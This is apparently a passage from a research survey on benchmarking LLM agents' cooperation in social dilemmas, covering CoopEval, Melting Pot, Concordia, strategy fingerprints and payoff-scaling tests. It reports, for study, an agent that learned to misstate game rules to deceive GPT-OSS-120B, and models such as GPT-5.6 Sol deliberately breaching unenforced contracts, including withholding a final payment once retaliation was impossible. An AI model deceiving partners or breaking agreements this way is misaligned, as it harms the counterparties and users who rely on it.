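In repeated games, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while those of Qwen models of every size rose slightly on average. Teo concludes that the models have a conditional response but do not update it as the game goes on. A simpler possibility is that each model is responding to others whose contributions are also steady. For example, if four copies of a model each contribute 6 tokens plus half of what the others gave on average, and all start at 12, they will stay at 12 for the whole game, because 6 + 12/2 = 12. Human groups often include free riders, whose low contributions lead conditional cooperators to give less. To test Teo's explanation, a researcher could add a scripted free rider to the group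 and see whether the model's contributions fall as its schedule predicts.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, describe responses in another way that works when moves are amounts. Their agents bid for a shared resource or choose how much of a product to make. Leaving out a term that discourages unequal moves, each agent acts as if it were maximising

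own payoff + θ × (estimated payoffs of the others).

θ ranges from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for an agent that cares only about the total payoff. In the fitted model, θ drops almost to zero after another agent stops cooperating and shrinks as the end of the game approaches. However, the fitted θ may partly reflect the prompt for cooperative play, which explained the benefits of low bids and advised the agent to punish exploitation.

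### Fingerprints of strategies written as code

Willis and colleagues ask a model to describe a complete strategy in words and then turn it into a computer program, instead of asking for its moves. They use two types of instruction, prosocial and selfish. Each type comes in four wordings, such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic", so that the results don't depend on a single word. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of three models, three games and two types of instruction, for a total of 9,216.

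A program can be tested in far more situations than a researcher could put to a model. Willis and colleagues ran each program through every possible history of the other players' moves in a four-player, seven-round game. An agent sees only how many of the other three players cooperated in each earlier round, so each round has four possible results. There is one possible history before the first round, 4 before the second, 16 before the third and so on up to 4,096 before the seventh, for a total of 5,461. Some programs use chance, so the researchers ran each history 30 times and recorded how often the program cooperated. The resulting list of 5,461 cooperation rates is the strategy's behavioural fingerprint.

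Willis and colleagues compare the prosocial and selfish sets by measuring the distance between their average fingerprints. They then divide this by the typical distance of a strategy from its own set's average. A value of 1 means the gap between the sets is as large as the usual spread within them.

| Game | Model | Cooperation, prosocial | Cooperation, selfish | Distance between sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
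| Public goods | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Public goods | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% | 0.9 |
| Public goods | GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Collective risk | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 19% | 1.7 |
| Collective risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 70% | 22% | 1.3 |
| Collective risk | GPT-5.4 Mini | 91% | 24% | 2.0 |
| Common pool | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 28% | 0.7 |
| Common pool | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33% | 12% | 0.6 |
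| Common pool | GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 15% | 1.4 |

Every model wrote more cooperative strategies under the prosocial instruction, but Gemini's changed the least. In the public goods game, Gemini's average prosocial fingerprint was closest to a rule that cooperates only if all three other players cooperated in the last round. Claude's and GPT's were closer to a rule that cooperates if at least one other player did. If all four players use either rule, they cooperate in every round and earn the maximum. If one player always defects, the other three stop cooperating under Gemini's rule but continue under the more lenient one.

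The cooperation rates in the table count every history equally, however unlikely, so they don't predict how often the strategies would cooperate in a real game. Three-quarters of the histories lead up to the last round, so the averages mainly reflect how a strategy behaves in that round. Gemini's selfish strategies for the public goods game cooperated much more than the other models' in every round but the last, yet their overall rate of 14% is only slightly higher. The difference in earlier rounds matters in play, since groups made up entirely of these strategies still achieved good welfare.

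The 5,461 histories vary only the other players' moves, so they do not show how a strategy that never defects would respond after defecting by mistake. Covering the 20-round games that Willis and colleagues used elsewhere would take about 366 billion histories.

The fingerprint also does not show how the same model would behave if it chose each move itself, since the model may write a careful rule and then fail to follow it in conversation. If a developer deploys the program, this is not a problem, and the developer can inspect the code in advance.

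### From a description to a ranking

None of these methods determines which strategy is best. A cooperation rate of 91% is wasteful in the collective risk dilemma, where only half the group needs to contribute. A large drop in cooperation after exploitation protects a model from a persistent defector, but grim trigger, which has the largest possible drop, performs badly when players make mistakes.

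Pal and colleagues ranked the strategies they had inferred by running tournaments between them. They held one tournament for each of 15 versions of the questions, and Claude came first in 12 when strategies also played against their own copies. But against *always defect*, Claude's original strategy earns only 0.50 per round, while GPT-4o's earns 1.00.

The tournament results also depend heavily on which models take part. With the strategies from the first experiment, Claude, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama never defect first, so every match among them ends in a tie at the ceiling of 3 points per round. Only matches against Gemini, which defected in 18% of its opening moves, can separate them.

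## Which partners should a model be scored against?

A player's payoff depends on its partners' moves as well as its own, so a cooperation score has meaning only relative to a population of partners. Suppose players meet in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs used earlier. A share c of the partners always cooperate, a share r play tit-for-tat, and a share d always defect. Two strategies then earn these averages:

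tit-for-tat = 300c + 300r + 99d

*always defect* = 500c + 104r + 100d

Tit-for-tat scores higher only if 196r is greater than 200c + d, so reciprocators must slightly outnumber unconditional cooperators. A researcher could reverse the ranking by adding a few unconditional cooperators, without changing either strategy.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Agents that train together can adapt to one another's habits and then fail with strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds, to test for this. Each test scenario combines a substrate (the physical environment and its rules) with a background population of other players. Developers can train their agents in the substrate as much as they like, but the agents first meet the background players in the test.

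*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expands the original benchmark to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority, and the scenario usually shows whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and often have to work out the conventions of the group they have joined. Agents that cooperate only with agents like themselves could do well as residents and badly as visitors.

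Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the background players. Agapiou and colleagues chose it partly because Melting Pot includes purely competitive games, where the total reward of all players is always zero. But an agent can raise this score by exploiting cooperative background players, so Agapiou and colleagues propose a secondary measure, the average reward of the background players, which would fall if the tested agents harmed them.

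*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that applied the design to four substrates. The organisers trained background players to show particular behaviours, such as cleaning a shared river only when others were cleaning. In the final phase, 23 teams' agents faced 51 scenarios that the teams could not inspect, and eight teams beat the best existing baseline. In an earlier phase, the teams had received scores on 12 of these scenarios and could revise their agents, so the scenarios were not entirely new.

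A high rank in the contest was not good evidence of cooperation. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model to estimate each entry's social abilities from its scores and from labels of what each scenario demands. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winning team had also hard-coded its solution for specific environments, and Tešić and colleagues suspect that at least one leading team had optimised for conditions where cooperation was unnecessary. Their ability estimates depend on the labels, which they think need refining. Even so, the contest shows that testing agents with unfamiliar partners is of limited use if the agents can score well by ignoring them.

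### The Concordia contest

A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, applied the same design to language agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of text-based situation: merchants haggle over fruit, workers decide whether to strike, friends choose a pub, villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma. All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and wrote only the code around it, such as memory and instructions, so the contest compared different ways of using one model.

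Scores showed no general ceiling effect. On a scale from 0 (each scenario's theoretical minimum) to 1 (its maximum), agents averaged 0.426 overall and nearly 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline "rational agent". Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that the organisers had labelled in advance as requiring skills such as persuasion or negotiation.

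Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have overfitted to the practice scenarios. The change in partners may also have contributed, because the practice partners were all inclined to cooperate and some of the final ones were not.

Smith and colleagues ranked agents mainly by Elo, a chess rating system that estimates strength from results against other players. They acknowledge that Elo is sensitive to noise when agents are closely matched, so they also tried three methods from voting theory. The same three agents came out on top each time. The best entries then played one another to decide the winner, so the final order depended on which agents had qualified.

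Elo ratings suit social dilemmas poorly if a "win" means earning more than one's partner. Tit-for-tat could never win a match by that definition, yet it can finish a tournament with the highest total payoff.

The choice of opponents sometimes matters little. *SocialGym* (2026), a benchmark of multi-player games for LLMs, recalculated its Elo ratings against each group of opponents separately. Ratings moved by 8 points on average, which changes the chance of beating an equal opponent by about one percentage point. The type of game had a larger effect. The rankings in simple matrix games, bluffing games and economic games each differed from the overall ranking by more than noise. Researchers can run the same check on a social dilemma benchmark before assuming its ranking would hold with other partners.

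### CoopEval's games and mechanisms

CoopEval, the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues that appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, scores models in cross-play across four dilemmas.

- The prisoner's dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep or contribute one unit, and contributions grow by half before the group shares them equally.
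- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 extra and the other player loses $2. If the prices are equal, both simply receive that price.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate, but an investor whose partner keeps everything gets 0 and the partner gets 20.

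In the last two games, a selfish player has to reason about the other player's reasoning. The investor, for example, should hold back only because it expects its partner to keep the returns.

Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of mechanism that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. With repetition, the same players meet again. With reputation, players get new partners each round but see each partner's recent record. A fuller version of reputation also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.

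With mediation, players can delegate their move to a mediator that follows a rule everyone knows, such as cooperating if all players delegate and defecting otherwise. With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their moves. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a contract requiring a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2 would leave the defector with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating would be the better move whatever the partner did. The models propose the mediators and contracts and vote on which to use.

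The six configurations were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximise its own points and ran nearly every match-up three times, for more than 50,000 interactions in total. The table gives the average payoff across models and games, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after models that earn more have spread through the population.

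| Mechanism | Average against all models | Average after replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium under each of these mechanisms. The differences in the middle column therefore reflect how the models used the mechanisms, not how much cooperation the mechanisms allowed. Reputation worked badly partly because the models hardly rewarded cooperation. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record yet.

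### What happens when better-earning models spread

The average against all models treats the six configurations as equally common. Replicator dynamics instead describe a population in which users gradually switch to whatever earns more. In a standard version, each step changes a model's share as follows:

new share = old share × (model's payoff / average payoff in the population)

Suppose *always cooperate*, tit-for-tat and *always defect* each start with a third of the population and play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Their average payoffs are 200, 233 and 235. The share of *always cooperate* then shrinks, which leaves defectors with fewer partners to exploit, and after one step tit-for-tat has the highest average payoff. Defectors eventually die out. The final population is about four-fifths tit-for-tat and one-fifth *always cooperate*, and both average 300.

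A ceiling has therefore reappeared. The final payoffs separate the defector, which would now earn only about 185, from the other two strategies. But because the defectors are gone, the payoffs no longer separate the strategy that anyone can exploit from the one that defends itself.

CoopEval shows a similar pattern. After 1,000 steps, the population averages under repetition, mediation and contracts were between 0.99 and 1.00. Without a mechanism, the same process lowered the average to 0.02, close to the floor. These averages weight each model by its final share, so models that have almost disappeared have little effect on them.

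Tewolde and colleagues also report what each model would earn in the final population, and these scores still separate weak models from strong ones. With mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.25 and Qwen3-30B 0.61, while the other four scored between 0.92 and 1.00. The individual scores are therefore better for comparing models, because the population average mainly measures how well a mechanism works once models that use it badly have lost their share of the population.

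### Deviation ratings and scores above 1

CoopEval's third score comes from *Deviation Ratings* (2025). This method treats choosing a model as a game in which each user picks a model and receives the payoff it earns. It finds an equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which no user would gain by switching to a fixed alternative. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a user who switches to it. Ratings are therefore never above 0, and the best models are closest to 0.

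Adding exact copies of a model to the pool changes a plain average but not the deviation rating. For example, if a developer entered five copies of an easily exploited model, every exploitative model's average would rise.

CoopEval converts these ratings into ranks and averages the ranks over the four games. The results for contracts show how much the choice of score matters.

| Model | Average against all models | Payoff in the final population | Average rank by deviation rating |
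|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.14 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.06 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.37 | 4.8 |

Claude ranks below Qwen by average payoff but above it on the other two scores. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, so it loses points against occasional defectors such as GPT-4o and Qwen. This matters less once those models become rare. However, the two models' order by average payoff is uncertain, because the margin of error on Claude's average (0.29) is larger than the gap between them (0.22).

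Both Gemini configurations averaged more than 1. In all four games, universal cooperation gives the players the highest possible total, and contract payments only move points between players. A model can therefore score above 1 only if other players score below 1. The extra 0.14 in the 1.14 score came at other players' expense, so it isn't evidence of better-than-perfect cooperation.

### Mixed groups and imitation

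In larger groups, researchers can vary the partners gradually. Willis and colleagues varied the ratio of selfish to collective strategies, which each model had written as code, and sampled 200 groups at each ratio.

Welfare fell as the share of selfish strategies grew, but at different points for different models. In the public goods game, welfare dropped sharply for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini when about 40% of the strategies were collective. GPT's groups came close to the lowest possible welfare when most strategies were selfish, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's groups did well at every proportion. In the common-pool game, Gemini's groups of 4 also did well at every proportion, but its groups of 64 reached a welfare efficiency of only 50% even when every strategy was collective. A test with a single group size could therefore have made Gemini look like the most or the least robust model.

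In the collective risk dilemma, where only half the group needs to contribute, welfare was highest when about half the strategies were collective. High welfare required about 40% collective strategies for Claude, 45% for GPT and 50% for Gemini.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who copy each other's choices. In each generation, every user's assistant plays four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compares results with one random peer and copies that peer's model and type of instruction with probability

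1 / (1 + e^(−gap)),

where the gap is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, both on a scale from 0 to 1. At equal payoffs the probability is 50%, and it rises only to 52.5% when the peer is ahead by 0.1. Small advantages still add up over 2,000 generations. A few random changes keep any model or instruction from disappearing for good. The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

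| Game | Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23% in the collective risk dilemma is as bad as a complete failure to cooperate. When everyone in a group of 64 defects, welfare efficiency is 24% rather than 0%, because total welfare is lowest when the group falls just one contributor short.

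Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance differences between groups. If half the users choose the collective instruction, about one in 16 groups of 4 consists entirely of those users, while almost no group of 64 does. The high earnings of these groups encourage other users to imitate them. Group size also changes the incentives, at least in the public goods game, where a contributor gets back less of each unit contributed in a larger group.

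The drop in large groups is compatible with CoopEval, where the spread of successful models increased cooperation, because the rules differ. CoopEval's mechanisms let players respond to particular partners or bind them in advance, whereas Willis and colleagues' agents see only how many others cooperated. In a large group, an agent that stops cooperating to punish one free rider also hurts everyone else. Evolved welfare therefore depends on the game and its rules as much as on the models.

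Population size also matters. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) seats LLM agents at tables of six and compares populations of different sizes. With 6 agents, the whole population shares one table, so each agent compares itself only with players in the same game, where a free rider earns at least as much as any contributor. With 30 agents, payoffs are averaged over many tables, so poor results at tables full of free riders can lower the average payoff from free riding.

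### Fixed probe partners

Scores from different years are hard to compare when a model's partners are other models, because developers keep releasing new ones. A partner with a fixed strategy avoids this problem. Researchers can also calculate the most that any player could earn against it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* does this by trying every possible sequence of the model's ten moves against a scripted partner.

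*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* used fixed partners to evaluate Advantage Alignment, a training method that adjusts ordinary reinforcement learning. It makes an agent favour moves that help its partner when the agent's own recent results have been good, and moves that hurt its partner when those results have been bad. The researchers trained a small Qwen model with this method and tested it in a game where two players divide ten coins. In each round, one player values each coin at 10 and the other values each at 1, but neither knows at first who has the higher value. They exchange messages, and then both say how many coins they want. If every coin goes to the player who values it more, each player earns 50 per round on average.

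In training, the cooperators in this test were rewarded for the sum of both players' payoffs, and the defectors only for their own. The table gives the average payoff per round for the agent named on the left.

| Agent | With an Advantage Alignment agent | With a cooperator | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 | 26.2 |
| Cooperator | 37.1 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Defector | 30.0 | 50.6 | 27.5 |

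Self-play scores don't show how an agent performs against a defector or whether it exploits cooperators. The cooperator ranks first in self-play with 49.9, but it loses most of that against a defector. The Advantage Alignment agent earns somewhat less in self-play and loses much less to a defector. It also exploits cooperators, earning 44.9 against one while the cooperator earns 37.1.

Each of the three agents scores highest with some choice of partners. The cooperator scores highest in self-play. With one cooperator and one defector as partners, the defector averages 39.1, Advantage Alignment 35.6 and the cooperator 33.7. With all three agents as partners, Advantage Alignment averages 37.6, the defector 36.0 and the cooperator 34.8. These last gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs.

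A model can also be scored against a partner that learns to exploit it, which is a harder test than a fixed defector. When the researchers trained an agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model set to reason briefly, the agent learned to misstate the rule that decided who valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false claim and gave up coins. An agent trained the same way against the Advantage Alignment model found no such weakness and ended up cooperating. But two of the eight Advantage Alignment training runs had ended in greedy behaviour, so the method does not reliably produce robust agents.

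### Earning more by breaking contracts

Probe partners can also show whether a model's high payoff comes from breaking agreements. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026) simulates a customer and a supplier who agree on a catering contract and then carry it out over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Nobody enforces the contract. To study how models carry out contracts separately from how they negotiate them, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol 180 ready-made contracts and told them to maximise their own payoff.

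One partner was a conditional complier, which honours the contract until the other side breaks it. Another was an exploiter, which never pays or delivers. The researchers also used the conditional complier as the reference agent and compared its results with the models'. The table shows the models' results as suppliers.

| Supplier | Profit with conditional complier | Same, without gains from breaches | Games in which it breached first | Profit with exploiter |
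|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.9 | 41.1 | 42% | −19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.7 | 39.5 | 16% | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 | 44.9 | 29% | 0 |
| Reference agent | 49.0 | 49.0 | 3% | 0 |

Claude and GPT earned more than the reference agent with a cooperative customer, but only because they broke contracts. When the researchers removed payoffs from weeks when a model was in breach, both earned less than the reference agent. All three models eventually cut off the exploiter, but Claude and Gemini lost money before doing so.

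With a cooperative supplier, all three models earned more as customers than the reference agent did. GPT earned the most, 366 against the reference agent's 344, and breached first in 90% of games. It typically withheld the last payment after all the goods had arrived, when the supplier could no longer respond. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of suppliers'.

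Breaches remained common even when a supplier had a 95% chance of being able to comply, so difficulty alone does not explain them. Telling the models not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches considerably and also reduced the models' payoffs. The results therefore describe models instructed to maximise payoff, which is still a realistic case because many users would give an agent that instruction.

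### A minimal panel

A small panel of partners can cover most of these weaknesses. It would include a copy of the model, an unconditional cooperator, a defector, a reciprocator such as tit-for-tat, a late defector, and a few models the developer has not tested against.

Playing against a copy of itself gives the model's self-play score. An unconditional cooperator tests whether the model exploits trust, and a defector tests how much it loses before protecting itself. With a reciprocator, the model has to recognise that defecting now will reduce its later payoffs. A late defector cooperates long enough to earn trust and then stops, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it withheld the last payment, which tests whether the model stays alert after a good start. Unfamiliar models add behaviour that simple scripts lack, such as persuasion and deception, and a developer cannot tune a model to their exact rules.

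The table shows what five fixed strategies earn with the first five partners over 100 rounds. The late defector here cooperates for 50 rounds and then always defects.

| Strategy | Copy | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Late defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 300 | 99 | 300 | 199 | 240 |
| Grim trigger | 300 | 300 | 99 | 300 | 199 | 240 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 300 | 300 | 50 | 300 | 175 | 225 |
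| Always defect | 100 | 500 | 100 | 104 | 300 | 221 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 150 | 210 |

Every strategy except *always defect* scores the same against the first, second and fourth partners. A benchmark that used only those three would have a ceiling at 300, and adding the two defecting partners removes it. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger still tie against every partner, but their moves would differ against a partner that defected late and returned to cooperation near the end.

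The partners' payoffs belong in the results too, since the 500 that *always defect* earns leaves its partner with nothing.

### Does choosing the panel choose the winner?

One objection to any such panel is that the choice of partners determines which strategy wins. This is largely true when strategies are ranked by average score. Tit-for-tat has the highest average in the table, but if the researcher removes only the tit-for-tat partner, its average drops to 224.5 and *always defect* moves into first place with 250.

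Some comparisons don't depend on which partners are selected. Tit-for-tat earns at least as much as *always cooperate* with every partner in the table, so it scores at least as high under any weighting of these partners. Whether it outscores *always defect* does depend on the weights, because each earns more with some of the partners. A benchmark can report the first kind of comparison as a ranking and the second as a trade-off. It can also recalculate the ranking with each partner left out in turn and mark the positions that change.

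Under replicator dynamics, models that earn more become more common as partners, but the evaluator still has to choose the starting models, and the outcome depends on that choice. The process can also eliminate partners needed to test robustness. Deviation ratings prevent anyone from changing the ranking by adding copies of an existing partner, but adding a new kind of partner can still change it.

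The weights are best based on the mix of partners the model will meet in use. A company whose agents deal mainly with one another has reason to give self-play a lot of weight, while a purchasing agent on an open market is likely to meet more exploiters and late defectors. A general benchmark has many users, and no single set of weights will suit them all. If its developers publish the results for each partner separately, users can apply their own weights.

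## Which changes to the game separate models again?

Models that tie at the top or bottom of a benchmark may score differently when researchers change the game instead of the partners. Researchers can vary the stakes, the number of cooperators needed, the supply of a shared resource, or the help and power agents have. Each change can also create score differences unrelated to cooperation, for example through unfamiliar numbers or harder arithmetic, so researchers need a way to rule those out.

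### The point at which a model switches

A cooperation rate describes behaviour in one setting, while a switching point is the setting at which a model starts cooperating as cooperation becomes more worthwhile. Two models that always defect in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma both have a cooperation rate of zero, but one may start cooperating with much less incentive than the other.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, looked for such points in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. They instructed nine models to maximise their own points and told each one how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Each player got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and its partner 0. Each model answered ten times at each similarity level.

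Similarity matters to a selfish player who treats its own choice as evidence of what its partner will choose. Suppose both players plan to defect and one considers cooperating. If the partner would change its mind in the same way with probability s, the player expects 2s from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Cooperation therefore pays once s exceeds 50%. A cooperator in this game always gives up 1 and its partner always gains 2, so the rule can be written as

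switching point = cost to the cooperator / benefit to the partner.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it did, six of the nine reached full cooperation at a similarity between 60% and 80%, somewhat above the predicted 50%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, and GPT-4o mixed its answers at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80% but fell back to zero at higher levels. Because it has no single switching point, researchers need to publish the cooperation rate at every similarity level tested.

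Kundu and colleagues then changed the payoffs for five of the models. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, with predictions calculated from the rule above.

| Change | Cost | Benefit | Predicted switch | Observed switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 50% | 60% to 80% |
| All payoffs multiplied by 3 or 10 | 3 or 10 | 6 or 20 | 50% | Little change |
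| Partner gains 3 more from cooperation | 1 | 5 | 20% | 10% to 30% |
| Partner gains 7 more from cooperation | 1 | 9 | 11% | 10% to 30% |

These three models switched earlier when the ratio of cost to benefit fell, but not when only the size of the numbers grew, which is good evidence that they were responding to the incentive. GPT-5.4 mini still never cooperated. Claude cooperated earlier, but its cooperation still dropped at high similarity.

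The number of players had a separate effect. In a three-player public goods game, a contributor loses 0.5 and each of the other two gains 0.5, so the predicted switch is again at 50%, but the models had much more difficulty cooperating.

A model can switch late without being selfish. Philosophers disagree about whether a player should count its own choice as evidence in this way. Under causal decision theory, the rival view, the choice cannot affect an independent partner, so a selfish player should defect even at 100% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini often reasoned like this. An early switch does not indicate kindness, because the models' written reasoning almost always cited their own payoff and rarely the group's.

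Some models also responded to scores that carried no information. When Kundu and colleagues told models that the similarity score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it. Even so, when the meaningless score reached 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. A test that uses a similarity score therefore needs a placebo like this, so that researchers can separate the effect of real information from the effect of a high number.

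### Varying the risk

A benchmark can instead vary the probability of a disaster. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they miss a target of 120 units, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. Each player keeps an expected 40 × (1 − p) units if nobody contributes, and 20 if the group splits the target equally. The equal split is therefore better for the group only when p is above 50%.

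No model switched at that point under the original prompt. Four of the five models, all but Grok 4.20, contributed close to the fair share of 20 at every risk above zero. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even at zero risk, when there was no disaster to avert. Human groups under the same rules had reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

The original prompt set no goal. The researchers then told the models in neutral wording that only their own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives average contributions per player.

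| Model | Original prompt, zero risk | Goal stated, zero risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna are indistinguishable at a risk of 90%, but at 10% GPT-5.6 Luna contributes less than half as much as the other two. The neutral wording alone had changed little at zero risk, so stating the goal accounts for most of the drop there.

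Attitudes to risk complicate the comparison at 10% risk. A disaster leaves a player with nothing, so a very cautious player might prefer to contribute 20 units even when the danger is small. Claude and Gemini may be this cautious, or they may respond only to whether any risk exists. Zero risk is a cleaner test because caution then gives no reason to contribute.

### Changing only the units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the best choice for a player who cares only about the payoffs, so it should not change cooperation. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tests this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which players try to keep their penalties low. The researchers multiplied the basic penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 by ten different factors, ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models each played 200 games against copies of themselves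 at each scale, for a total of 10,000 games.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok had both the lowest and the highest cooperation rates of any model, so a researcher could rank it last or first just by choosing the units. Averaging across models hides most of this variation. The average rate moved by only 15 percentage points because some models became more cooperative at scales where others became less so.

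Most of the change happened at or below the basic scale, and the penalties include fractions only at the three smallest scales. Larger penalties had no consistent effect, and Kundu and colleagues likewise found that multiplying payoffs by 3 or 10 made little difference. Small fractions may be unusual in the text that models learn from, and the game's story about a criminal interrogation may matter more when the penalties look trivial. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

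The scale also changed the effect of a one-line personality instruction. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more after reading "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". Claude and Gemini did the opposite at larger scales. Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale.

Rescaling the payoffs separates models by a weakness in how they handle numbers, so it is more useful as a control. If a model's switching point moves when a researcher changes the benefit-to-cost ratio but not when only the units change, the researcher can attribute the movement to the incentive.

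### When extra cooperation is wasted

*Always cooperate* can reach a perfect score in self-play because most benchmarks use games where more cooperation always raises the group's total. Threshold games remove that advantage, as in the four-player collective risk dilemma described earlier, where two contributors are enough.

| Number of contributors | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each non-contributor | Group total |
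|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |

A third contributor gives up 1 unit and helps nobody, so self-interest and the group's interest both favour keeping it. A model that contributes anyway has either misjudged the others' choices or followed a habit.

Identical agents that move at the same time can easily misjudge what the others will do. In a single round, if each player contributes independently with the same probability, the best probability is about 77%. This gives an expected total of 8.6, barely more than the 8 they get by all contributing. Over repeated rounds they can do better, for example by choosing at random until exactly two contribute and then all repeating their last move. The total then rises to 10, although the same two players contribute every time.

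Yuan and colleagues call a related difficulty the symmetry trap. Copies of a model that reason alike pick the same task when they should divide the work. In one of their tests, two copies that could not communicate never completed the job when the researchers switched off randomness in their answers, even if one was labelled "leader" and the other "follower". A total of 8 in the threshold game may therefore reflect poor coordination rather than excessive generosity. A researcher can tell the two apart by letting a model choose last, after it has seen two others contribute.

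Willis and colleagues found signs of excess cooperation in strategies that models wrote as code. Under collective instructions, the strategies for this game were closer to *always cooperate* than those for the other two games, even though only this game needs just half the group to contribute. Groups that cooperate this much are also easy to exploit, because a newcomer who defects earns more without endangering the threshold. This may be one reason why selfish instructions spread when users copied successful peers.

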